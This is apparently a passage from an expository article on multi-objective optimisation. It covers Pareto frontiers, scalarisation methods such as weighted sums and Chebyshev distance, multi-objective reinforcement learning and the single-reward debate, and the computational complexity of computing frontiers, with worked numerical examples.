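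Another definition selects the point farthest from the straight line between the two ends of the frontier. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) uses this definition after rescaling both objectives from 0 to 1. In the running example, the line is f1 + f2 = 4, and the farthest point is again (1, 1).

Giovannelli and colleagues also describe a definition by Deb and Gupta that counts how often each option on a list minimises a weighted sum as the weights vary. In the running example, the weighted sum with weights 1 − t and t equals (x − 2t)² plus a term that does not depend on x, so the option nearest to 2t minimises it. If the options are x = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and the weights are evenly spread, the three middle options tie for first, each minimising the sum for a quarter of the weights. Each end option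 minimises it for an eighth.

### Payoff tables and the nadir point

Rescaling objectives to a common range requires the ideal and nadir points, and the usual shortcut for finding them is a *payoff table*. To build one, the analyst minimises each objective separately and records the values of all the objectives at each minimiser. The best value of each objective in the table gives the ideal point, and the worst gives an estimate of the nadir point. *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (2026) defines the nadir point by these worst values, but notes that other work calls the estimate a "pseudo" nadir point to distinguish it from the real one.

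The estimate can be too high if a minimiser is not efficient. Suppose another flight takes four hours, like D, but costs 500 euros. Minimising duration alone might return this flight, and the worst price in the table would then be 500 euros instead of 310. Breaking ties by price prevents this.

With three or more objectives, the estimate can also be too low, and breaking ties does not fix this. In the earlier example with four vectors, the table omits (1, 1, 9). After rescaling by the table's values, that vector's third coordinate is 4.5, when the maximum should be 1.

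The true nadir point can depend on options like this one, which minimise no single objective. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) points out that finding such options means exploring regions that are good on a few objectives and poor on the rest, which is a drawback when the number of evaluations is limited. Those regions are also of little interest to someone looking for a single good compromise.

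For some problems, the payoff table gives the exact nadir point. If the objectives are the squared distances to three points, the efficient set is the triangle with those points as corners. Each objective is convex, so its largest value on the triangle occurs at a corner. The payoff table includes that value because each corner minimises one of the objectives.

### The effect of rescaling

Dominance depends only on which of two values is smaller, so applying a strictly increasing function to an objective, such as converting euros to cents, leaves the Pareto set unchanged. In every row of the table, the efficient options are those from 0 to 2. Slopes and knees can change, as the running example shows.

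| Objectives | Slope at x = 1 | Options where the slope is −1 | Option farthest from the line between the ends | Is x = 0 properly efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 and f2 | −1 | x = 1 | x = 1 | no |
| f1 and 9f2 | −9 | x = 1.8 | x = 1 | no |
| f1 and f2² | −2 | x ≈ 1.16 | x ≈ 0.82 | no |
| √f1 and √f2 | −1 | all between 0 and 2 | none, since the frontier is straight | yes |

Multiplying f2 by 9 moves the knee based on the worst ratio from x = 1 to x = 1.8. The point farthest from the line stays the same, because a change of units multiplies all distances from the line by the same factor. Squaring f2 does move that point. Taking square roots of both objectives removes the knee and makes x = 0 properly efficient, since gaining one unit in one objective then always means losing exactly one unit in the other. A change of units cannot do this, because it only multiplies each ratio by a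 constant.

Rescaling each objective so that its ideal value is 0 and its nadir value is 1 removes the dependence on units. *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part* (2018) defines the "centre" of a frontier as the point, on the line from the ideal point to the nadir point, that is closest to the frontier. With two objectives and an unbroken frontier, the line crosses the frontier, and the crossing corresponds to the same option in any units. With three objectives, the line can miss the frontier, and the closest point may then depend on the units.

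These methods still depend on the ends of the frontier. Among flights A, B and D, B is the knee because it is farthest from the line between the ends. Suppose an airline adds a flight that costs 2,000 euros and takes 3.9 hours. It is the fastest flight, so it is efficient and becomes the new end of the frontier. The gap between the lowest and highest prices grows from 190 to 1,880 euros, and the knee moves from B to D, even though B, D and the value of the traveller's time have not changed.

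## Which efficient points a single combined score can find

Ordinary optimisation algorithms minimise one number, so most methods for computing efficient options first combine the objectives into a single score, a step called *scalarisation*. Scalarisation can fail either because the minimiser of the score is not efficient or because some efficient options never minimise the score, whatever weights or limits the user chooses.

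The objective vectors A = (0, 10), B = (6, 6) and C = (10, 0) show how the methods differ. None dominates another, so all three are efficient.

| Score to minimise | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum, (f1 + f2)/2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | A or C |
| f1, subject to f2 ≤ 7 | excluded | 6 | 10 | B |
| Equally weighted Chebyshev distance from (0, 0), max(f1, f2)/2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | B |
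| f1, with f2 used only to break ties | 0 | 6 | 10 | A |

### Weighted sums

The weighted-sum method minimises

w1f1(x) + … + wmfm(x),

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. If all the weights are positive, every minimiser is efficient, for the reason given in the existence proof for compact sections. If some weights are zero, a minimiser is still weakly efficient, since an option strictly better on every objective would have a smaller sum. Another option may dominate it, but only by tying with it on the weighted sum, so a unique minimiser is always efficient. Miettinen (1994), in *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*, proves these facts without assuming convexity, along with Geoffrion's result that positive weights always give properly efficient options.

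No weights select B. If f1 has weight w and f2 has weight 1 − w, A scores 10(1 − w), C scores 10w and B always scores 6. The scores of A and C add to 10, so at least one of them is at most 5, which is lower than B's score.

An efficient point is *supported* if it minimises some weighted sum with non-negative weights, not all zero. A and C are supported, but B is not. Vectors with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and minimising the sum means sliding this line towards lower values until it is about to leave the attainable set. The line touches A or C last, because B lies above the segment between them.

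Das and Dennis (1997) use a geometrical argument of this kind in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* to explain why weights reach all parts of a frontier only when it is convex. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* shows that if the whole frontier bulges towards worse values of the objectives, weights can find only its ends. For example, every point on the quarter circle f1² + f2² = 1 with both objectives non-negative is efficient, but every weighted sum is smallest at (0, 1) or (1, 0).

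In a convex problem, where the feasible set and all the objectives are convex, every efficient option z minimises some weighted sum. The proof has three steps.

1. Let D contain all attainable vectors and every vector worse than one of them. D is convex, and so is the set of vectors strictly better than f(z) on every objective. The two sets have no vector in common, because z is efficient.
2. A hyperplane therefore separates them. Its coefficients w1, …, wm are not all zero, and the weighted sum of any vector in D is at least as large as that of any vector strictly better than f(z). None of the coefficients is negative, because D contains vectors with arbitrarily large values of each objective.
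3. Vectors strictly better than f(z) can be arbitrarily close to it, so no vector in D has a smaller weighted sum than f(z). Hence z minimises the weighted sum.

Some of the weights may have to be zero, as at the two ends of the running example. When the objectives and constraints are linear, positive weights are enough, but Miettinen warns that standard algorithms for linear problems usually return only corners of the feasible set. Changing the weights does not make these algorithms return the efficient points between two corners, because those points minimise the same weighted sum as the corners do.

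Weights can also express importance poorly. Suppose a third objective duplicates f1. Equal weights of one third then count f1 twice and select A, which scores 10/3, against 6 for B and 20/3 for C.

### The Arrow–Barankin–Blackwell theorem

Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that if the attainable set is compact and convex, every efficient vector is a limit of vectors that minimise weighted sums with all weights positive. The same happens in the running example, where x = 0 requires a zero weight on f2. Giving f2 a small positive weight t selects x = 2t, which approaches 0 as t does.

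In *ABB theorems*, Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina (2024) sketch a proof that slightly widens what counts as an improvement. For an efficient vector v, it runs as follows.

1. Let a gain on one objective count as an improvement even if it brings very small losses on others.
2. Among the attainable vectors at least as good as v in this wider sense, pick a vector u that no attainable vector improves on in the same sense. Compactness guarantees that there is one.
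3. Because the attainable set is convex, a hyperplane separates it from the improvements on u, so u minimises a weighted sum. All the weights are positive. If an objective had zero weight, a gain on it with tiny losses elsewhere would count as an improvement but would raise the sum.
4. Now shrink the tolerated losses towards zero. In the ordinary sense, only v itself is at least as good as v, so the vectors u converge to v.

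In economics, the weights act as prices. According to Daniilidis and colleagues, the theorem shows that allocations supported by a price system can approximate every optimal allocation of commodities.

Convexity is needed to guarantee that weights can get close to every efficient vector. According to *Proper efficiency and cone efficiency* (2017), properly efficient vectors come arbitrarily close to every efficient vector even without convexity, provided that at least one properly efficient vector exists and the attainable set meets a closedness condition. But no weights select B or anything near it, even though B is properly efficient, like every efficient vector in a finite list.

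The theorem can also fail with infinitely many objectives. Daniilidis and colleagues give a counterexample in the space of infinite sequences whose squares have a finite sum. With signs reversed for minimisation, it is the set of sequences y with y1 ≥ yn² for every n ≥ 2 and with squares adding up to at most 1. The zero sequence is efficient, because y1 cannot be negative and y1 = 0 forces every other entry to be 0. No positive weights select it, because when a > 0 is small enough, the sequence (a, −√a, 0, 0, …) has a negative weighted sum, w1a − w2√a, while the zero sequence has a weighted sum of 0.

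No other efficient sequence is within distance 1 of zero. A nonzero sequence in the set has y1 > 0, and its later entries tend to 0. If its length is below 1, some late entry can be lowered slightly without breaking either condition, so the sequence is not efficient. The theorem holds here only in a weaker sense, in which each entry converges separately but the distance need not shrink.

### Even weights and uneven points

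Evenly spaced weights do not always give evenly spaced points, even when weights can reach the whole frontier. Suppose the second objective in the running example is 9(x − 2)² instead of (x − 2)². If it has weight t and f1 has weight 1 − t, the minimiser is x = 18t/(1 + 8t). Eleven evenly spaced values of t from 0 to 1 give x = 0, 1, 1.38, 1.59, 1.71, 1.8 and five more values from 1.86 to 2. None of these points lies between 0 and 1, although that interval is half of the Pareto set.

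The spacing depends on curvature because each choice of weights selects the part of the frontier with a particular slope. At a sharp corner the slope changes abruptly, so many different weights return the same point. With the vectors (0, 10), (1, 1) and (10, 0), every weight on f1 between 0.1 and 0.9 selects (1, 1). All points on a straight stretch have the same slope, so they correspond to a single choice of weights.

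*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) used 100 evenly spaced weights to design a beam fixed at one end and found such clustering. It attributes the irregular spacing partly to this dependence on slope. The algorithm that minimised each sum also contributed, because it sometimes stopped at a poor local optimum.

A finer grid of weights fills the gaps, but the computation required grows quickly. If each weight is a multiple of one tenth, there are 66 combinations for three objectives, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches* (2024) compares systematic grids with random weights and looks for ways to avoid redundant combinations.

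In 1998, Das and Dennis published *normal boundary intersection*, a method that spaces out starting points in objective space instead of spacing out weights. With two objectives, it has three steps.

1. Minimise each objective separately, and draw the line segment between the two resulting vectors.
2. Place starting points evenly along the segment.
3. From each starting point, move in a fixed direction towards lower values of both objectives, as far as the attainable set allows.

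With more objectives, a flat surface replaces the segment. Das and Dennis proved that the method spreads its points evenly and does not depend on the relative scales of the objectives. For two objectives, a search direction parallel to the line from the nadir point to the ideal point makes the results independent of scale. With this direction, eleven evenly spaced starting points in the example with 9(x − 2)² give x = 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.

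The method can also find unsupported points such as B, which lies on the line through the midpoint of A and C, (5, 5), in the direction (1, 1). However, it can return dominated points. If (7, 9) were also attainable, it would be the only attainable vector on the line through the starting point (4, 6), so the method would return it even though B dominates it. Lecture slides by de Weck and Willcox at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommend filtering out such points afterwards.

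*On the normal boundary intersection method for generation of efficient front* (Shukla, 2007) instead reformulates the problem so that every result is at least weakly efficient. One way is to accept any attainable vector that is at least as good as a point on the line. On the line from (4, 6), the best point for which such a vector exists is (6, 8). B is at least as good as that point, so the method returns B.

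### Capping all objectives but one

The *ε-constraint method*, which Miettinen traces to a 1971 paper by Haimes, Lasdon and Wismer, minimises one objective and puts upper limits on the others:

minimise fk(x) subject to fj(x) ≤ εj for every j ≠ k.

Any solution is weakly efficient, because an option strictly better on every objective would meet the same limits and have a lower fk. A unique solution is also efficient, but if several options tie for the lowest fk, the method may return one that another dominates. For example, if (6, 7) were attainable, it would tie with B on f1 under the limit f2 ≤ 7, and the method might return it even though B dominates it.

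Setting each limit εj to fj(x*) makes any efficient option x* a solution, with or without convexity, because an option within those limits that had a lower fk would dominate x*. In the example, limits on f2 of at least 0 but below 6 select C, limits of at least 6 but below 10 select B, and limits of 10 or more select A.

To check whether x* is efficient, one can solve this problem m times, minimising a different objective each time and limiting the others to their values at x*. The option is efficient exactly when it solves all m problems. Corley's 1980 method avoids this repetition by minimising a positively weighted sum of the objectives with a cap on each one. As in the existence proof, its solutions are always efficient, and it can find every efficient option. For example, capping both objectives at 7 leaves only B.

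The extra limits can make a problem harder to solve. Finding the route with the lowest total score through a road network stays easy when each road's score is a weighted sum of time and money, but it becomes much harder in general when total spending is capped. Limits are also hard to choose without knowing the frontier. A limit below 0 on f2 leaves no options, and a limit of 10 or more has no effect.

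### Weighted Chebyshev distance

The *weighted Chebyshev* method minimises the largest weighted distance from a reference point z:

max over i of wi(fi(x) − zi).

The reference point is usually the ideal point or a point slightly better than it on every objective. With (0, 0) as the reference point, a weight on f1 between 0.375 and 0.625 selects B, a larger weight selects A and a smaller one selects C. The method can reach B because the vectors with equal scores form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can fit into dents in the frontier.

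With positive weights, any minimiser is weakly efficient, since an option strictly better on every objective would reduce all the distances, including the largest. On a finite list, at least one minimiser is efficient, because an efficient option that dominates a minimiser must also have the minimum score. But a tie can again include an option that is only weakly efficient. With weights 0.6 and 0.4, for example, both B and (6, 7) score 3.6.

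Miettinen proves that the method can reach every efficient option x*, whether or not the problem is convex. If z is strictly better than the ideal point on every objective, set wi = 1/(fi(x*) − zi). All the weighted distances at x* then equal 1. An option with a lower score would have every weighted distance below 1, so it would be strictly better than x* on every objective, which is impossible. (Dividing the weights by their sum makes them add up to 1 and does not change the minimisers.)

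Evenly spaced Chebyshev weights can still waste computation by returning the same endpoint repeatedly. For two objectives, *Multi-objective variational curves* (2023) calculates the interval of weights outside which this happens. In the running example with reference point (−1, −1), every weight on f1 below 1/6 gives x = 2, and every weight above 5/6 gives x = 0.

Weighted sums and Chebyshev distance are the two extremes of a family of methods that minimise the sum of wi(fi(x) − zi)^p for p ≥ 1. The case p = 1 is the weighted sum, up to a constant, and the limit as p grows is Chebyshev distance, if the weights are suitably rescaled. With equal weights, B has a lower sum than A and C once p exceeds about 1.36. If B were (9, 9), p would have to exceed about 6.6, so no finite p is large enough for every problem.

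Adding a small multiple of the sum of the objectives to the Chebyshev score removes ties with dominated options. Miettinen notes that every solution the method finds is then efficient, but that it may no longer find every efficient option. With equal weights and ρ(f1 + f2) added to the score, B scores 3 + 12ρ and both A and C score 5 + 10ρ, so the method no longer finds B when ρ is greater than 1.

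Another difficulty is that the maximum has kinks where the largest distance switches from one objective to another, which slows down gradient-based algorithms. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace it with the smooth function

μ log(exp(w1(f1(x) − z1)/μ) + … + exp(wm(fm(x) − zm)/μ)),

where μ > 0 controls the amount of smoothing. This score is never below the Chebyshev score and exceeds it by at most μ log m. For convex objectives, getting within δ of the minimum Chebyshev score takes on the order of 1/δ steps, compared with 1/δ² for a standard method applied to the maximum itself.

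Smoothing also removes the problem of ties when all weights are positive. Any improvement then lowers the sum of exponentials, so every minimiser is efficient. But too much smoothing can make some efficient options unreachable. With equal weights and μ = 1, B scores 3.69, lower than the 5.01 for A and C. At μ = 10, B scores 9.93, higher than their 9.74, because heavy smoothing makes the score behave like a weighted sum. Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the method reaches every efficient option when μ is small enough. If the frontier is convex, any μ works.

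They also trained models that convert weights directly into options, and measured how much of the volume dominated by the true frontier each model missed. On a rocket injector design with three objectives, the missed volume was 0.142 for weighted sums, 0.027 for Chebyshev distance and 0.011 for the smooth version.

*Few for Many* (2024) extends the smooth method to choosing a small set of options that together serve many objectives. It scores each objective by the best option in the set and minimises the worst of these scores. The best pair from A, B and C is A and C, since one is perfect on f1 and the other on f2. B is the best single compromise but adds nothing to this pair.

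### Lexicographic order

A *lexicographic* method ranks the objectives by importance. It minimises the most important one, then uses each later one only to break the ties that remain. The result is always efficient, because an option that dominated it would have to tie with it on each objective in turn, and so could not be better on any of them.

The method reaches few options. Putting f1 first selects A, putting f2 first selects C, and neither order selects B. With m objectives, the method can produce at most m! different vectors, one for each order, however large the frontier is. Miettinen points out that the less important objectives may have no influence, because the process stops as soon as one option remains.

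Sufficiently unequal positive weights reproduce any lexicographic choice on a finite list, but they may not on a continuous frontier, as x = 0 in the running example shows.

### Tossing a coin

If the chooser tosses a fair coin to decide between A and C, the average result is (5, 5), which dominates B. Changing the odds moves the average along the segment from A to C.

Like B, any unsupported point in a finite list, meaning one that no weights select, is strictly worse on every objective than some mixture of the other points. Otherwise, the separation argument for convex problems would produce weights that select it.

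Whether that mixture is a better choice depends on what the chooser scores. Suppose she wants to minimise the larger of the two objectives, max(f1, f2). If she scores the average of the outcomes, the coin toss scores 5 and beats B, which scores 6. If she scores each outcome first and then averages the scores, the toss scores 10, because A and C both score 10, and B wins.

Scoring the average outcome makes sense when gains and losses accumulate over many repetitions, as with a delivery fleet's fuel use and delays. When someone will experience only one outcome, such as a patient choosing a treatment, it makes sense to score each possible outcome and then average the scores. With a weighted sum, the two approaches always agree, because the average of the weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages.

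### Sequential decisions

The same distinction matters when each decision affects later ones. In a *Markov decision process*, an agent observes a state and chooses an action, and the two together determine the immediate costs and the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. With discounting, a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from experience, usually maximises rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.

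With finitely many states and actions, the average discounted costs of all randomised policies form a convex set. The proof represents each policy by how often it takes each action.

1. For a given policy, let ρ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s.
2. For every state s′, the total of ρ(s′, a) over all actions equals the probability of starting in s′ plus γ times the total of ρ(s, a)P(s′ | s, a), where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a.
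3. Conversely, any non-negative table that satisfies these equations comes from a policy. In each state, the policy chooses action a with probability proportional to ρ(s, a).
4. The tables therefore form a bounded set defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities, and each average cost is a linear function of the table. The attainable set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners.

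*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for processes that end after a fixed number of steps, so positive weights are enough to reach every efficient policy, as in other linear problems. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that, for fixed weights, the task can be solved by value iteration, a standard algorithm for a single reward.

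If A, B and C are the results of three actions in a one-step process, a deterministic policy can reach only these three points, so B is efficient but unsupported. In a longer process, memory can partly replace randomness. If the same choice recurs forever with γ = 0.9, alternating between A and C, starting with A, gives discounted averages of about (4.74, 5.26), which dominate B. A deterministic policy without memory cannot alternate here, because there is only one state. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that when all objectives have the same discount factor, randomised policies without memory suffice for Pareto optimality, but deterministic ones in general do not.

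Even with randomisation, weights may give poor control over which policy an algorithm returns. With equal weights, A, C and every mixture of them score 5, and with any other weights only A or only C is optimal. An algorithm that minimises weighted sums may therefore never return a mixture. Qiu and colleagues show this with two actions with rewards (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), and recommend Chebyshev scores, for which different mixtures are optimal under different weights. Limiting one objective can also select a particular mixture. For example, minimising the average f1 while requiring an average f2 of at most 7 selects A with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3, for an average of (3, 7).

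Chebyshev scores offer weaker guarantees when the policy is a neural network or another model whose average rewards are not convex in its parameters. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses them in this setting, but guarantees convergence only to approximately stationary points, which need not be efficient.

### Coverage sets

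If the chooser's preferences are unknown or may change, an algorithm can prepare several policies in advance. For every choice of non-negative weights, a *convex coverage set* contains a policy that minimises the weighted sum. For every available policy, a *Pareto coverage set* contains one that is at least as good on every objective. With the deterministic choices A, B and C, a convex coverage set needs only A and C, while a Pareto coverage set needs all three.

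The convex coverage set is enough for a chooser who uses a weighted sum. It is also enough for a chooser who scores average costs in some other way, if she prefers lower costs and may randomise between the policies in the set. A chooser who scores average costs with max(f1, f2) but must act deterministically also needs B, so she needs a Pareto coverage set.

Even a Pareto coverage set may be inadequate for a decision-maker who scores each outcome separately. Suppose one policy always gives (5, 5) and another tosses a fair coin between (0, 10) and (10, 0). Both have the same average, so a coverage set may include the toss and omit the certain result. But if she scores outcomes by max(f1, f2), where lower is better, the certain result scores 5 and the toss always scores 10. Building a coverage set for her requires comparing whole distributions of outcomes.

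Such a chooser may also need to remember past costs. Suppose that chance gives her A or C on the first day, she chooses between them on the second, and her overall cost is the larger of the two totals. Even if everything else about the second day is the same, she should choose C after A and A after C. Either way the totals are (10, 10), whereas repeating the first day's result would make the larger total 20.

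### The dispute over a single reward

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from an agent maximising reward. They argued that this reward, a single number, can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that one number cannot account for important features of intelligence and that agents should receive a separate reward for each objective.

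Expected utility theory gives the best general argument for using a single score. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, they match the ranking of the gambles by the average of a single number assigned to each outcome. The preferences must rank every pair of gambles, be transitive, have no sudden jumps, and satisfy *independence*, which means that mixing two gambles with a third in the same proportion does not change which of the two is better.

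The number need not be a weighted sum of the objectives. Scoring each outcome by max(f1, f2) is consistent with all four conditions and selects B over A, C and the coin toss. Weights cannot select B, but this is an argument only against adding up the objectives with fixed weights, not against using a single number.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that justifies the weighted sum in one important case. Suppose the objectives are the costs to different people, measured on their own utility scales, and that both the individuals and the overall judge satisfy the conditions of expected utility. If the judge is indifferent between two gambles whenever all the individuals are, the overall cost of a gamble depends only on the individuals' expected costs. For the judge and for each individual, the cost of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the costs of its outcomes,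 so the overall cost must be a weighted sum of the individual costs, up to a constant. If the judge also favours whatever benefits some people and harms none, the weights can all be positive.

In this setting, failing to select B is not a defect, because both people expect to do better from the coin toss. But in 1967 the economist Peter Diamond pointed out a consequence of Harsanyi's conditions that many people reject. If A and C are equally good overall, the toss is only as good as either. Someone who prefers the toss because they think it is fairer to give both people a chance than to impose the whole loss on one of them violates independence. A defender of expected utility can reply that a fair procedure is part of the outcome and should count in its score, but the score then depends on more than the two costs.

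Vamplew and colleagues raise the problem of unsupported points and also point to preferences, such as lexicographic order, that no single number can represent. Suppose a score ranked all pairs (f1, f2) with coordinates between 0 and 1 lexicographically. For each value r of f1, (r, 0) beats (r, 1), so there is an interval between their scores. Intervals for different values of r do not overlap, and each contains a rational number. But there are uncountably many values of r and only countably many rational numbers, a contradiction. Expected utility excludes such preferences because they have sudden jumps, so the objection is only as strong as the case for treating one objective as infinitely more important than another.

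Later work has identified limits on what a reward given at each step can express. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), showed that justifying the usual sum of rewards over time requires restrictions on preferences beyond the conditions of expected utility. Skalse and Abate (2023) found that a single reward that depends only on the current step cannot express most multi-objective tasks. The two-day choice between A and C is an example, because the value of the second action depends on the first. Including the running totals in the state solves this problem, because a single reward at the end can then depend on them, but it gives the agent more states to learn about.

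This change also lets one number handle many cases in which averages seem to matter. If the coin toss is repeated 1,000 times, the larger of the two totals averages about 5,126, compared with 6,000 for choosing B every time. Scoring the final totals by their maximum therefore favours the tosses, even though scoring a single result the same way favours B.

Silver and colleagues also argued that maximising a single cumulative reward is the general problem, and that solving it would solve special cases such as multi-objective learning. Vamplew and colleagues argue the reverse, that a single reward is a special case of a vector reward, with only one entry. Under suitable assumptions, both claims are true of what the methods can represent, but neither shows which method would be better for building intelligent agents.

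Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution optimises a single quantity, reproductive fitness, but argue that the animals it produces pursue several goals, such as relieving hunger and avoiding pain, on different timescales. However, an animal can have several internal signals and still have one overall measure of success, so this evidence shows more about how animals are organised than about whether one number could describe their preferences. Vamplew and colleagues also accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation and the acquisition of knowledge, but argue that maximising one reward would make a very capable artificial agent more likely to behave harmfully.

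Their most practical argument is that priorities can change, and it holds even if a single number represents the agent's preferences at every moment. With equal weights, A and C both have a weighted total of 5, so an agent that observes only the total cannot tell them apart. If the weights change to 0.8 on f1 and 0.2 on f2, A becomes better, with a total of 2 against 8 for C. An agent that recorded both objectives can calculate this at once, whereas one that recorded only the total has to try the actions again. Qiu and colleagues later proved a guarantee of this advantage in reinforcement learning. Their algorithm first explores without knowing the weights, then computes near-optimal policies for any number of weightings without exploring again.

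## How many points a frontier has and what it costs to compute

Each run of a scalarisation method returns one efficient option, so the computation needed for a whole frontier depends on how many points it has. A problem with two linear objectives and 50 yes-or-no choices can have a frontier of more than 10^15 points, which is too many to list. Some researchers therefore compute an approximate frontier, which can have far fewer points. Others have shown that a little random noise in the data makes such large frontiers extremely unlikely.

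### The Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm

The *knapsack problem* is to choose the most profitable selection from n items without exceeding a weight limit, called the capacity. We can instead treat weight as an objective to minimise and profit as one to maximise, and compare all 2^n selections. For any capacity, at least one optimal selection is efficient, because a selection that dominates an optimal one weighs no more and earns no less, so it is also optimal. Given the frontier, we can therefore solve the problem by taking the most profitable point within the capacity.

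In 1969, Nemhauser and Ullmann published an algorithm that builds this frontier one item at a time. *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (Röglin, 2020) describes it as follows.

1. Start with a list that contains only the empty selection.
2. Copy every selection on the list and add the next item to each copy.
3. Merge the copies with the originals and delete every dominated selection.
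4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no items are left.

Suppose three items have weights 2, 3 and 4 and profits 5, 4 and 10.

| Item added | Merged list of (weight, profit) | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0), (2, 5) | none |
| 2 | (0, 0), (2, 5), (3, 4), (5, 9) | (3, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 0), (2, 5), (4, 10), (5, 9), (6, 15), (9, 19) | (5, 9) |

Five of the eight selections remain. With a capacity of 8, the best is (6, 15), which consists of items 1 and 3.

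The algorithm can safely delete a dominated selection early because adding the same item to two selections preserves dominance between them. For example, item 1 alone dominates item 2 alone, so items 1 and 3 together dominate items 2 and 3 together. The algorithm therefore never constructs the selection of items 2 and 3, which would be (7, 14).

If the list is sorted by weight, so are the copies, and one pass through both lists can merge them and delete each selection whose value is no higher than that of a lighter one. The running time is then proportional to the total length of all the lists. A single pass no longer works with three or more objectives, but a 1975 method by Kung and co-authors filters N vectors with d objectives in time of order N(log N)^(d−2).

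The same approach finds efficient routes. The Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm stores the shortest distance found so far to each place. Its two-objective version stores a list of undominated routes to each place, extends them along each road and deletes any that become dominated.

### Exponentially many efficient options

The lists can double in length at every step. Suppose item i has a weight and profit of 2^i. Every selection then has a profit equal to its weight, so a more profitable selection is always heavier. No two selections have the same total, because each corresponds to a different binary number. All 2^n selections are therefore efficient. With three items, the eight totals are 0, 2, 4, ..., 14. With 50 items, there are about 1.1 × 10^15 efficient selections.

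A single decision can be easy even when the frontier has many points. In this example, the binary digits of a whole-number capacity show which items to take.

Conversely, a frontier with few points can be hard to compute. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, an unproved assumption written P ≠ NP. *Approximate Pareto Frontiers for Submodular Utility and Cost Tradeoffs* (2026) studies sets whose utility has diminishing returns as they grow. If the cost is a whole number from 1 to n, the frontier has at most n points, but finding them exactly is NP-hard. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis state in *On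 the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* that even for shortest paths with two objectives, deciding whether a given vector is on the frontier is NP-hard.

A more modest goal is an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the combined length of the input and the frontier. Röglin reports a proof by Bökler and co-authors that no such algorithm exists for two-objective shortest paths unless P = NP. The question is open for the knapsack problem. One obstacle is that the intermediate lists can be much longer than the final one. But Könen and Röglin (2025) report in *Parameterized Algorithms for Computing Pareto Sets* that this does not happen in experiments or in random models of the input, so algorithms whose running time depends on the intermediate lists are still useful.

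A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all the nodes of a network without forming a loop. No known algorithm for spanning trees meets even this weaker standard in general. Könen and Röglin give one for networks of small *treewidth*, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. They also applied their approach to simplifying maps by merging neighbouring buildings into shapes with a small total area and perimeter. Their program found whole frontiers for real maps with treewidths of up to 22.

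### Combining partial frontiers

Many of these algorithms combine the frontiers of two parts of a problem. If each of a journey's two legs has n efficient options, there are n² combinations, many of which may be dominated. *Pareto Sums of Pareto Sets* (2024) presents algorithms that avoid storing all n² combinations. It also argues that no algorithm is likely to take much less than n² time, even when only about n combinations are efficient. *Approximating Pareto Sum via Bounded Monotone Min-Plus Convolution* (2026) therefore uses approximation.

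The argument assumes that *min-plus convolution* takes essentially n² time. This is the task of finding the smallest value of a_i + b_(k−i) for every k, given two sequences a and b. The assumption is now known to be false. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, simplifying and strengthening a proof by an internal Anthropic model. One hypothesis concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The other was that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes in a network takes essentially n³ time. Their algorithm lowers the exponent to 2.9995.

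A faster shortest-path algorithm also speeds up min-plus convolution. Cutting the sequences into blocks of length √n turns the convolution into about √n products of √n × √n matrices, with addition in place of multiplication and the minimum in place of the sum. Each product takes about as long as a shortest-path problem with √n nodes, so the total running time has exponent 0.5 + 2.9995/2 = 1.99975, which is below 2. This removes the reason for thinking that there is no faster way to combine frontiers, but does not by itself provide one.

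The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, has been refuted, along with its strong form. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) describes OpenAI's refutation, which has a machine-checked proof, and *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) gives another. Lower bounds that assume either form of the hypothesis have therefore lost that support. Results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected, because an algorithm that runs in less than exponential time need not run in polynomial time.

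### Approximate frontiers with few options

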